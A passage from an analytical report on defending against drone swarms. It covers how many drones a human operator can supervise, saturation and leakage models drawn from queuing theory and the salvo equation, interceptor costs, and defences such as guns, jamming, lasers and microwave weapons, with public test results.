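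The study is also too small to rule out modest effects. In the first part, 16 people saw each change four times, giving 64 answers per change. If about half the answers were right, chance would typically shift the result by six percentage points in either direction. A small change in flock size could therefore have affected accuracy without a noticeable difference in the results.

The study also cannot show how many drones a trained crew can watch, because its participants were laypeople who had nothing at stake and did not have to decide what to do about any drone. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag a vanished drone, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The study does give a reason to test crews on raids that grow suddenly, since a crew that copes with a steady 16 drones may make more mistakes when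 8 become 16 in a few seconds.

### Fan-out

Someone in charge of several machines has to give them instructions as well as watch them, and this takes time. Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a machine can work well enough by itself before it needs attention again. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. A simple estimate is:

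fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can operate unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of its operator's time. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to six other drones for 10 seconds each, then return to the first one just as it needs help. The fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or seven machines.

Seven is a ceiling, reached only if the drones need attention one at a time and the operator loses no time between them. If the operator takes another five seconds to recall what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to 15 seconds and fan-out drops to five. If jamming cuts the time a drone can manage alone to 20 seconds, a 10-second interaction allows three drones. A person can shorten those 10 seconds only so far, but engineers can lengthen the neglect time a great deal. Drones that manage alone for ten minutes would give a fan-out of 61.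 Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because the result varies so much with the task, the controls and the machines' behaviour.

A person's average workload can also hide the moments when several machines need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be while helping ten robots to learn a task. In the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, one robot needed 42 seconds of help over a run of 1,365 seconds, so ten would take up 31 per cent of the person's time. The estimate comes from measurements of a single robot and does not show how long the others would wait. If the robots needed help at random moments, two or more would need it together about 4 per cent of the time, and a waiting robot could pause. Drones in a mass attack arrive together and do not pause, so a person would have to decide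 about many of them at once.

*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a test closer to war, in which people supervised several Tomahawk missiles in a simulation. Their performance and grasp of the situation were markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Studies of air traffic control showed a similar decline above 16 aircraft. In both cases, people gave only high-level instructions rather than steering by hand. Cummings and colleagues warn that the figure of 16 applies only to those tasks and displays. People with different equipment have supervised many more.

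### One commander and a hundred robots

In November 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for the last field exercise of a programme on robot swarms in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team's swarm had small quadcopters and wheeled robots, with simulated vehicles added on some days. The commander gave orders to real and simulated vehicles in the same way. The swarm had to search the town, deal with hostile people and bombs, and find a particular person. Printed codes on walls and boxes represented the people and bombs, so that the robots' cameras could recognise them easily.

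The commander stood in a room with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander loaded a mission plan the team had prepared, signalled the start of each phase, and added orders as information came in, such as to survey a certain building. A central program could choose suitable robots near the building. Each robot then planned its own route and tried to get round obstacles, and the quadcopters flew home when they had finished. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

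On 16 November, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, in a two-hour shift. Throughout the exercise, sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software used these to estimate workload every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, counted as overload. The share was 16 per cent during the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible in front of important visitors.

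Faults caused commanders more trouble than the number of vehicles did. The longest overload of the exercise came on 17 November and lasted over four minutes, when the radio network was failing and the commander was trying to get orders through to simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic choice of robots and had to pick each vehicle by hand. The same commander recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

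The low overall figure of 3 per cent comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. A commander of a hundred robots has far more to look at, so the estimate is weakest on visual workload, the part that matters most. While one person commanded the swarm, others changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the communications.

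The exercise showed that an expert can direct about a hundred cooperative machines by giving orders to groups, but not that anyone can watch that many individually. Operators in combat in Ukraine still control much smaller groups, of at most 25 drones according to Militarnyi.

### Why a hostile swarm is harder

Each robot at Fort Campbell reported its position, battery level and current task to its commander. A defender gets no such reports from attacking drones and has to infer what each one is doing from its track. The track may be wrong, and it does not show where the drone will turn next.

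The commander could give one order to many machines at once, and on 16 November a single order was meant for nearly sixty vehicles. An air defence crew can also give one order to fire at sixty tracks, but first somebody has to be confident that none of them is an airliner or a friendly interceptor. The commander, who was sending friendly robots to look at buildings, did not have to make this check.

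Friendly machines can also wait. On 17 November, network faults kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half, while the team restarted its equipment several times. Wheeled robots that had finished a task stayed where they were until a new order came. Attacking drones, however, keep coming even if the defender's radar fails. A commander can redirect a robot sent to the wrong building, but a crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft cannot undo the mistake.

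An attacker can choose the number of drones, their directions and their arrival time to make the defender's work as hard as possible. The team at Fort Campbell, by contrast, planned its own launches by region so that its quadcopters would not collide. A defender who uses interceptor drones must supervise those drones, which send back data and follow commands, while also judging the attacking drones, which do neither for the defender.

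### Quiet hours and sudden work

Most of the time, an air defence crew has nothing to shoot at. *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), cites research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Even highly motivated operators find it hard to pay proper attention to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Hawley and colleagues warn that too little work can be even more troublesome than too much, though designers usually look for overload first. Some designers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but this often fails because a person can write down an event without thinking about what it means.

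Automation can make the problem worse. Machines take over the routine work and leave people the tasks that were too difficult or too expensive to automate. Hawley and colleagues argue that these leftover tasks may not form a coherent job, so the operator never builds a clear picture of what the system is doing. When something goes wrong, the operator has to intervene in a situation they have not been following closely. They may also accept the machine's recommendation without checking it, which is called automation bias.

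When the raid begins, the same person suddenly has too much to do. Cummings and colleagues note that military work often alternates between long inactivity and short bursts of urgent decisions, and that people need time to understand the situation when a burst comes. In a 1991 experiment they cite, participants received the best possible rule for ordering their tasks, but when time grew short enough, they could not apply it and fell back on much poorer shortcuts. An air defence crew that has learned a sound order for dealing with targets could abandon it in the same way.

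Advance warning of a busy period does not always help. In an experiment by Cummings and colleagues, software predicted when people controlling several drones would have the most work. The participants became so absorbed in improving their future schedule that they neglected definite problems in front of them. Too many alarms at once can have a similar effect. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time. The operators held on to several wrong explanations and ignored information that did not fit.

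People also tire when they have plenty to do. During the two-hour shift on 16 November, the Fort Campbell commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100. The commander said that by the end of shifts longer than three hours, they probably could not have gone on much longer standing up, although sitting down would have helped. Though not under attack, the team was working seven days a week and averaging 13.5 hours a day at the site, as a crew might during a long series of raids.

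Crews can take turns at the screen, but this takes more people. If each person watches for half an hour and then rests for an hour, one screen needs three people per shift, or nine for a day of three shifts. After each change, the new watcher also needs a moment to learn which tracks matter, and there may be little time for that during a raid.

### Following, judging and approving

The question of how many drones one person can handle has different answers for following individual drones, judging a group and approving separate engagements.

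People can usually follow about four individual objects by eye, or up to eight if the objects are slow and well spaced. Tracking software does most of this work for the operator, but the limit still matters when the software mistakenly swaps the tracks of two drones. The screen may show nothing wrong, so only someone who had been watching those two drones could notice, and an operator with a hundred tracks on the screen was probably watching others.

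People can keep track of far more drones by treating them as groups. Alzahabi and Cain (2021), in *Ensemble perception during multiple-object tracking*, found that people could track about four groups, however many objects each contained. They did worse when the objects in a group were further apart or stopped moving together. A defender can likewise treat forty Shaheds on the same course as one raid heading for a power station. But the attacker can make this harder by spreading the drones out and sending them along different routes. Even a defender who judges the raid as a whole correctly still has to pick out the decoys and any friendly aircraft nearby.

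The work of approving engagements one by one grows in proportion to the number of targets. If an officer needs ten seconds to read a track, check for friendly aircraft and give permission to fire, sixty drones take ten minutes, and any that can reach their targets sooner may get through. Two officers could halve the time if they divided the sky cleanly between them. When the two commanders at Fort Campbell shared the town, one felt that the workload had fallen, but the other felt that it had risen, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

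The officer could also approve all sixty engagements with one button. A human would still be in the loop, but would have judged the raid as a whole rather than each of the sixty objects in it.

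## How a defence becomes saturated

A defence is saturated when targets arrive faster than it can deal with them, which can happen through a shortage of people, engagement channels or shots. An engagement channel is the equipment or person needed to attack one target at a time, such as a guidance beam or an interceptor pilot. The stock of shots a defender can fire before reloading is called the magazine. An officer who approves sixty engagements with one button saves ten minutes, but each engagement still occupies a channel, and most also use up part of the magazine.

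### Counting the drones that get through

Leakage is the number or share of attacking weapons that get past the defence. If a defender attacks each target no more than once, the average leakage is:

leakage = N − p × min(N, H, C, M)

Here N is the number of attackers, and p is the chance that an engagement succeeds. H is the number of engagements people can approve in the time available, C is the number of engagements the channels allow in that time, and M is the number of shots in the magazine. "Min" means the smallest of the four numbers, because a defence cannot make more engagements than its scarcest resource allows.

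In this invented example, a defence has 300 seconds to stop 200 drones. Each of four operators needs 15 seconds per decision, so each can approve 20 engagements and together they can approve 80 (H = 80). Each of twelve channels needs 20 seconds per engagement, so each can complete 15 and together they can complete 180 (C = 180). Each engagement has a 0.8 chance of success. Atkinson and Kress, in *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, put the usual success rate of anti-missile interceptors above 0.8. Real crews may decide faster or more slowly, depending on their displays and what they must check.

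| Defence | Smallest number | Drones shot down | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each engagement | H = 80 | 64 | 136 |
| Automatic approval | C = 180 | 144 | 56 |
| Automatic approval, only 100 shots | M = 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Automatic approval, 24 channels | N = 200 | 160 | 40 |

Except in the third row, the magazine holds at least 200 shots. When a person approves each engagement, the channels are idle more than half the time. Automatic approval uses that idle time and stops another 80 drones. With only 100 shots, the same change stops 16 more, because the magazine is empty after 100 engagements. Removing the human from the decision helps only until the defence reaches its next limit. The defender could also keep human approval and add operators. Nine operators could approve 180 engagements, which is all that twelve channels can carry out.

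The value of a better interceptor depends on the same limits. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would stop 8 more drones if the crew can approve only 80 engagements, and 18 more if the channels can carry out 180.

Decoys make a shortage of approvals worse. Suppose 100 of the 200 drones are decoys and the crew cannot tell which. When each engagement needs separate approval, about half of the 80 engagements go to decoys, and 68 armed drones get through. Without the decoys, 36 of the 100 armed drones would get through.

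All these figures are averages. If each engagement succeeds or fails independently, chance would typically shift the 136 by about four drones in either direction. A fault that makes many engagements fail at once, such as an error in the radar data that every interceptor uses, would make the result far less predictable.

### Firing more than once

In the last row of the table, the defence fires once at every drone and misses 40, which get through. The 24 channels could carry out 360 engagements in the time available, so the crew could fire again at those 40 if they were still within range. About 8 would survive the second shot, and the defence would need about 240 shots instead of 200.

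This tactic, called shoot-look-shoot, saves ammunition because the crew check the result of one shot before firing the next. A crew without time to check can fire two interceptors together at each drone, which raises the chance of hitting it from 0.8 to 0.96. But 100 interceptors fired in pairs can attack only 50 drones and will shoot down 48 on average, whereas they would average 80 if fired one at a time. Atkinson and Kress prove that when the attackers outnumber the interceptors, a defender does best by never firing more than one interceptor before checking. The average number of kills is then M × p, the number of interceptors multiplied by the chance that each one hits.

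Their numerical examples mostly concern smaller raids, of 10 to 20 threats against 100 interceptors. In these, the first chance to check a result and fire again made a large difference, and a second added much less. They set aside the case in which the defender runs out of interceptors as mathematically "not very interesting" and less realistic. But that case is the important one for a mass attack, such as the one mentioned in their introduction, when Iran launched 300 drones and missiles at Israel in a single day in April 2024.

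Atkinson and Kress also assume that the crew can always tell whether an interceptor has destroyed its target. In practice, a crew might fire again at a drone that is already falling. Checking takes time, and a crew that first detects a drone at close range may have time for only one shot.

### The same drones over five hours

If the 200 drones come over five hours instead of five minutes, four operators can approve nearly every engagement. Military analysts have long used the mathematics of queues to study this problem. In *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Indifferent Clerks*, Barrer (1957), who worked at a US weapons evaluation group, analysed customers who leave if they are not served within a fixed time. Ma, Wu and Liu (2022), in *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory*, treat missiles as customers and ships as service desks, so a missile gets through if its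 wait for an interceptor is longer than its flight to the target.

Whether the operators can keep up depends on *r*, the number of operators the raid would keep busy. It equals the number of drones arriving each second multiplied by the seconds an operator spends on each. In the five-minute raid, a drone arrives every 1.5 seconds and takes 15 seconds to deal with, so *r* is 15 ÷ 1.5, or 10. Bocquet (2005), in *Queueing Theory with Reneging*, a report for Australia's defence science organisation, shows that when *r* is well above the number of servers, *c*, the share of customers served is close to *c*/*r*. Four operators can therefore handle about 4/10 of the drones, or 80 of the 200. For the twelve channels, *r* is 20 ÷ 1.5, or 13.3, so they can handle about 12/13.3 of the drones, or 180. These are the values of H and C in the first calculation.

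Over five hours, one drone arrives every 90 seconds on average, and *r* falls to 15 ÷ 90, or one sixth, so a single operator would be busy for ten minutes in every hour. The channels would be free most of the time, so the crew could fire a second shot at any drone they missed. If they have enough ammunition, about 8 drones get through, compared with 136 in the five-minute raid with the same four operators.

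But spreading out the attack does not help a defender who cannot refill the magazine in time. With 100 shots, the crew shoot down 80 drones on average and 120 get through, just as in the fast raid with automatic approval. The attacks on American forces in the Middle East from October 2023 strained the defence in this slower way. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe individual attacks of only one or two drones or missiles. The crews defeated most of them, but over time the attacks depleted American stocks of interceptors.

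A defence can also fall behind when it has enough capacity on average, because drones that arrive at random sometimes come close together. Suppose one arrives every five seconds on average, so that *r* is 3 and four operators have a quarter of their time to spare. If a drone gets through whenever it finds every operator busy, the share that gets through is:

(*r*ᶜ / *c*!) ÷ (1 + *r* + *r*²/2! + … + *r*ᶜ/*c*!)

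A whole number followed by "!" means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 4! is 24. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang derived this formula in 1917 to work out how many calls a busy telephone exchange would lose. With *r* = 3 and *c* = 4, the formula gives 21 per cent.

More drones get through if each operator handles only one quarter of the sky. Each operator then has an *r* of 0.75, and the formula with *c* = 1 gives a loss of 43 per cent. The loss is higher because a drone can get through in one quarter while the operator of another has nothing to do. Ma and colleagues found a similar benefit from sharing in a simulation of four ships attacked from four directions. Each ship could begin a new interception every 8.6 seconds on average, and a missile came from each direction every 8 to 10 seconds. Fewer missiles got through when any ship within range could intercept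 a missile than when each ship guarded one direction. However, the model assumes that every interception succeeds and ammunition is unlimited, and it ignores the effort of agreeing which ship takes which missile. At Fort Campbell, that kind of coordination made one of the two commanders feel busier.

Early warning reduces the losses from clustering because the crew can leave distant drones until later. According to Bocquet, a defence with enough warning can handle nearly every drone as long as *r* is no greater than *c*. If *r* stays above *c*, more warning hardly raises the share of drones handled, because the backlog keeps growing. A finite raid is easier to handle than an endless stream because the crew can work through the backlog while the last drones approach. Each extra minute of warning lets the four operators approve sixteen more engagements.

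### The salvo equation

The best-known equation for saturation comes from naval warfare. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes two fleets that fire guided missiles at each other in bursts, or salvos. The losses from one salvo are:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

ΔA = (βB − a₃A) ÷ a₁

| Quantity | Fleet A | Fleet B |
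|---|---|---|
| Ships at the start | A | B |
| Well-aimed missiles that each ship fires | α | β |
| Well-aimed enemy missiles that each ship can destroy | a₃ | b₃ |
| Hits that put one ship out of action | a₁ | b₁ |
| Ships that the enemy salvo puts out of action | ΔA | ΔB |

Suppose fleet A has three ships that each fire eight well-aimed missiles, 24 in all. Fleet B has four ships that can each shoot down five, or 20 together. Four missiles get through. If two hits put a ship out of action, fleet B loses two ships.

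With a fourth ship, fleet A would fire 32 missiles and 12 would get through, enough to put six ships out of action, though fleet B has only four. A third more missiles would produce three times as many hits. With two ships, fleet A would fire 16 missiles and fleet B would destroy them all. Hughes assumes that a defence stops every missile until it is saturated, and that every further well-aimed missile then hits. In the leakage formula, some defensive shots miss, so a few attackers get through even in a small raid. Real defences also miss, so a real threshold would be less sharp than Hughes's.

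Simulations of drones fighting drones also show a threshold. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) varies the number of defenders protecting one valuable target. As defenders are added, the probability of losing the target drops sharply over a narrow range. The number of defenders needed to bring it close to zero depends on the model and on how well the weapons work, so a planner cannot treat that number as a safe margin.

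Hughes's equations also show why it matters who fires first. Suppose each of fleet B's four ships fires four missiles, each of fleet A's three ships can shoot down four missiles, and two hits put a ship of either fleet out of action. If both fleets fire at the same time, fleet B sends 16 missiles, four get through, and each fleet loses two ships. If fleet A fires first, fleet B has two ships left to reply with eight missiles, and fleet A loses no ships because it can shoot down twelve.

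The basic equation doesn't account for time, crews or limits on ammunition, and it assumes that all ships in a fleet are identical and that the attacker's missiles are spread evenly over the targets. Hughes adds some of what is missing with multipliers between 0 and 1 for how well each side finds the enemy, how alert its crews are and how well they have trained. If fleet B in the first example were only half as ready as it should be, it would destroy 10 of the 24 missiles instead of 20, and 14 would get through instead of 4.

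Hughes did not expect the equation to predict battles. Thomas Beall, a student at the school, tested earlier equations of this family against 14 naval battles of the two world wars. They reproduced the main results, but only with inputs that nobody could have known beforehand, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Another student, Jeffrey Cares, compared the missile version with 275 battles in a computer war game. The results differed mainly because multiple ships aimed at the same targets and because some ships took many hits while others escaped.

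Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, applies the salvo equations to cheap drones, arguing that these drones resemble guided missiles more than bullets. The equations suit a raid in which one-way attack drones arrive together. Only one of the two equations applies to such a raid, because the launch sites may be hundreds of kilometres away and the defender cannot fire back at them with the same weapons. The equations are less suited to small drones that attack a front line all day, since those attacks are closer to a steady stream of fire.

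### Eight drones against a destroyer

In 2012, eight students at the Naval Postgraduate School simulated a simultaneous attack by eight small explosive drones on a single American destroyer near a foreign coast (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, *UAV Swarm Attack*). Four of the drones were Harpies, which home in on radar signals, and four were aircraft flown by people using radio control. All flew at 250 km/h, and any that survived the ship's defences had a 90 per cent chance of hitting it.

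The ship had three chances to detect each drone, the first at one kilometre, about 14 seconds before impact. Its defences were rapid-fire guns and smaller machine guns. The students left out its missiles and main gun, partly because civilians were nearby and partly because a missile cost far more than a drone. They used public data and placeholder values to keep the work unclassified, so the results do not measure how well a real destroyer would do.

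Over 500 simulated runs, an average of 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship. With ten drones, the average rose to 5.4. The two extra drones added about 1.6 hits, close to the 1.8 expected if nobody had fired at them. Eight drones were already enough to almost saturate the simulated guns.

The students then improved one part of the defence at a time. Better sensors changed little because the guns could not shoot down all the drones the ship had already detected. Better guns helped a lot at first. Against ten drones, two rounds of improvement cut the average from 5.4 hits to 2.0, but three more only cut it to 1.3. By then the guns were destroying nearly everything the sensors found, and the remaining hits came mostly from drones the sensors had missed. With the detection chances Balbuena and colleagues used, 12 per cent of drones would go undetected at all three checks, however good the guns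 were.

They also estimated what it would cost to equip 62 destroyers for twelve years:

| Defence against eight drones | Average hits | Cost for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Existing guns | 3.82 | – |
| More rapid-fire guns | 2.50 | $816 million |
| The same, with jamming | 1.56 | $1,844 million |
| The same, with jamming and radar decoys | 1.12 | $2,862 million |

The extra guns cost about $620 million for each reduction of one in the average number of hits. The decoys, which were added last, cost about $2.3 billion for the same reduction.

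Much has changed since the study. Its jamming worked against the four drones that needed a pilot's radio signals, but would not affect control of a drone like the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, which had no link to an operator. Eight or ten drones counted as a swarm in 2012, whereas Russia now sends Shaheds by the hundred. American warships have also fought off real drone attacks. On 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney began a ten-hour battle when the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked Israel. The simulated attack was over in seconds. A crew in a ten-hour battle has far more time for each decision, but has to stay alert for longer and make its ammunition last.

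### Price, value and production

Defenders often spend far more on a shot than the attacker spent on the drone. Atkinson and Kress price an interceptor missile at $2 million to $10 million, while Davis puts Houthi drones at $2,000 to $20,000 each. Davis's comparison of these drones with the American SM-3 interceptor, which costs more than $15 million, or at least 750 times as much, is misleading because the SM-3 is meant for ballistic missiles. Even a fair price comparison leaves out the value of what the drone would have destroyed.

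An interceptor is worth firing if the damage it is expected to prevent exceeds its price plus the value of saving it for a later target. Suppose a $1 million interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping a $50,000 drone. If the drone is heading for a $20 million transformer, the shot prevents $16 million of damage on average, although it costs twenty times as much as the drone. If the drone is heading for a $200,000 lorry, the shot prevents only $160,000 of damage on average, and the crew would do better to save the interceptor unless people are in danger.

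The same reasoning applies to a whole campaign. Davis writes that the United States spent $5 billion in a year on fighting the Houthis, whose attacks had added $200 billion to the cost of world shipping. If the operation had reduced that extra cost by even 5 per cent, it would have saved $10 billion, twice what it cost. But Davis also makes the more serious criticism that it made no measurable difference to shipping costs, and if that is right, the money was badly spent however cheap each shot was.

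In a long war, production rates can matter more than the prices of interceptors and drones. Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors and makes 200 a month, while the attacker sends 500 drones a month. If the defender fires once at each drone, the stock shrinks by 300 a month and runs out in a little over three months. After that, the defender can fire at only 200 of the 500 drones each month. If each shot has a 0.8 chance of success, an average of 340 drones get through. Cheaper interceptors help only if the defender can use the savings to get more of them.

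Davis reports that one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 drones a month and that Ukraine as a whole can make four million a year. These totals include small battlefield drones that could never reach a distant city, so they do not show how many interceptors a city would need. Davis also quotes a claim that the US Navy once fired a year's production of SM-3 interceptors in an hour. If that is even roughly right, factory output limited the supply of interceptors more than the budget did, at least in the short run.

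A cheap interceptor can also cost more overall if the defence needs too many of them. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares defending drones by the total cost of enough of them to win, rather than the price of one. In its simulations, when the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. If a defending drone is half the price but the defence needs ten times as many, the total cost is five times as high.

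Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that the United States buy large stocks of cheaper short-range interceptors. But they expect some drones to get through any defence, so they also call for passive measures that limit the damage. If concrete shelters halved the harm each drone does, 136 drones that got through would do as much damage as 68 would without them. A shelter works without an operator's approval, and it protects as well against the last drone of a raid as against the first, unless an earlier one has broken it.

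## Weapons and algorithms for stopping many machines at once

Defences against drones differ in how many targets they can attack at once and in how much of a person's time they take up. The pilot of an interceptor drone spends minutes steering it at a single target, whereas one person can fire a microwave pulse that disables every drone in its beam. The main defences compare as follows:

| Defence | Targets at once | Work for people during the raid | Main limits |
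|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | One per gun | One decision per target, or one for the raid if radar aims the gun | Short range |
| Guided rocket | One per guiding laser | One decision per target | Laser must stay on the drone |
| Missile | Several in flight | One decision per target | Price and stocks |
| Jammer | All drones in the beam that need the signal | Switching it on | Useless against drones that need no signal |
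| Laser | One | One decision per target | Seconds spent on each drone, weather |
| Microwave weapon | All drones in the beam | One decision per pulse | Range of a few kilometres |
| Piloted interceptor drone | One per pilot | Constant steering | Number of pilots, speed |
| Automated interceptor drone | Several in flight | One command per target | Speed, image recognition |
| Shelters, nets, dispersal | Any number | None | Partial protection |

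### Guns, rockets and missiles

A gun fires enough metal into a drone's path to hit a vital part. Some shells carry proximity fuses and burst near the drone, so a near miss can bring it down. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the US Army's land-based Phalanx gun fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. A newer Army vehicle has a 30-millimetre cannon that fires 200 a minute, which they consider too slow against small drones. At $80 a round, one second of firing at the Phalanx's top rate costs $6,000, a small fraction of the price of a missile.

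Guns have a short range, so their crews have little time. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Jet-powered drones fly about three times as fast as propeller-driven ones, which alone would cut a minute to 20 seconds, so six seconds is probably the worst case, in which the crew also notices the drone late.

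Rockets have a longer range than guns. The American APKWS, a small rocket with a guidance kit, costs $24,900, and its standard version steers towards a laser spot on the target. The laser must stay on the drone until the rocket arrives, so each laser can engage only one drone at a time.

Missiles carry better sensors and can reach much further, some of them hundreds of kilometres. A missile with its own radar can find its target at the end of its flight, which frees the launcher's crew to fire at another. Pettyjohn and Campbell list prices of $150,000 for a Longbow Hellfire, $480,000 for a shoulder-fired Stinger and $5.95 million for the Navy's SM-6. The Stinger homes in on heat, and small electric drones give off little. The Coyote, an interceptor built to counter drones, costs $126,500, but the US Army bought only 375 in 2022 and 2023 combined.

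### Jamming

A jammer transmits on the frequency a drone uses and cuts off the pilot's commands. The drone may then fly home or fall. Other jammers block satellite navigation signals, which pushes a drone off course, and a more elaborate method called spoofing sends it a false position. A single jammer can affect every drone in its beam that depends on the signal, and the crew can leave it running without deciding about each target. In Ukraine, Russian jamming of satellite navigation kept most American-made drones from working effectively.

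But jamming does nothing to a drone that doesn't need the jammed signal, such as the Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia. Other drones hop between frequencies, trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot or use a camera to finish the attack. The jammer's transmissions also reveal its position to the enemy and can cut the defender's links to its own interceptor drones.

### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part fails. The beam has to stay on that spot for several seconds and then move to the next drone. Suppose a laser has a range of three kilometres, needs five seconds for each drone and takes two seconds to change targets. If many Shaheds arrive together at 180 km/h, they cross that distance in a minute, and the laser can stop eight. Jet drones at 600 km/h cross it in 18 seconds, which is enough time to stop two.

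Dust and humidity weaken a laser beam, and the weapon needs a lot of power and cooling. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, the US Army sent four 50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East in 2024, and soldiers found them cumbersome and ineffective. The Army is still buying lasers. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in September the Army awarded AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract for its laser weapons, and the company expects to deliver dozens.

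A microwave weapon sends out a short, strong pulse of radio energy that disrupts or destroys a drone's electronics. Its beam is much wider than a laser's and doesn't have to stay on one spot, so it can disable many drones at once. Pettyjohn and Campbell say it is the only technology that appears able to disable large swarms of small drones at once. They use "small" for the two lightest American drone classes, which go up to about 25 kilograms, while a Shahed weighs about 200. A quadcopter drops almost straight down when its electronics fail, but a Shahed already diving at a building might still hit it.

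The energy from a high-power microwave weapon spreads out as it travels, so doubling the range takes about four times the power. The weapon reaches only a few kilometres, so a large airbase would need several. It is a last line of defence, because if it fails, the drones are too close for anyone to try something else. The pulse can also damage friendly electronics, so although the operator makes only one decision, they have to be sure about everything in the beam.

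### What the microwave tests measured

On 26 August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Epirus (2025) announced that Leonidas had disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them with a single pulse. Before the 49-drone test, it had defeated three drones on its left and then three on its right, brought one down inside a chosen zone, and disabled three at different distances simultaneously. In another run, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together. Leonidas brought that one down, left the other flying and then disabled it too.

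The 61 drones fell in only seven engagements. A weapon that failed in one engagement out of ten would have a 48 per cent chance of succeeding in all seven. The result is convincing evidence that one pulse can disable dozens of drones, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it would do so.

Epirus chose the audience and describes the event as "optimized for in-person viewing", within the restrictions of the test range. According to Unmanned Airspace, the news outlet Axios said that no other media were invited. Epirus says that the 49 drones were of two "threat representative" types, but it does not name the types, give the drones' distances or speeds, or mention any shielding. The weapon was a 2022 model, and the company expects its successor to have more than twice the range.

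Other public tests had similar results. In June 2026, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico (Scoles, 2026, *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*). A radio-wave weapon tested by the British Army the year before hit several drones at once with almost immediate effect, according to a government statement cited in *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025).

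Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that American tests create false confidence because they often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones and assess electromagnetic weapons crudely. This criticism matters more for microwave weapons than for guns. A shell damages any light airframe it hits, but the effect of a microwave pulse depends on the drone's wiring, casing and circuits. An attacker who expects microwaves can add shielding, though this adds some weight and expense. A test on unshielded commercial quadcopters would not show how much the shielding helps.

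A longer trial may answer some of these questions. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that the Pentagon has chosen Leonidas and three lasers for service members to operate at American bases for a year. According to Janes, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who runs the programme, told reporters in August that the science works but that the military still has to learn to use such weapons without closing the airspace over a base.

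Ross also doubts that the price of a shot is a good measure of cost, and gives the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy. Excluding crew and maintenance, that is $100,000 per drone if the weapon shoots down 60 in its lifetime, or $1,000 if it shoots down 6,000. A weapon that guards a rarely attacked base may therefore be expensive even if its electricity costs almost nothing.

A low cost per shot also does not help a crew identify a target. Scoles writes that US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser in Texas in February 2026 at what may have been a party balloon. Two weeks later, the military used a laser on an object it considered a threat that turned out to be one of the agency's drones.

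Some companies try to overcome the short range of microwave weapons by flying them to the swarm. Lockheed Martin said in July 2026 that its reusable MORFIUS X-Rotor could disable more than 50 drones in one mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*. The company was still planning more tests at the time.

### Shelters, nets and dispersal

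Nets and cages can stop a small attack drone before its warhead is close enough to do much harm, though they help less against bombs dropped from above. Camouflage can hide a target from a pilot and may also confuse image-recognition software. It is one of the few defences that could work better against an autonomous drone than a piloted one, because a suspicious pilot can look again. Concrete shelters protect against blast and fragments, but they are expensive and cannot move.

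Dispersal reduces what a single raid can destroy, but it gives the defender more places to guard. One microwave weapon might cover twenty aircraft parked close together. If the air force spreads them over five airfields, it needs five weapons or must leave some airfields less protected.

### Interceptor drones

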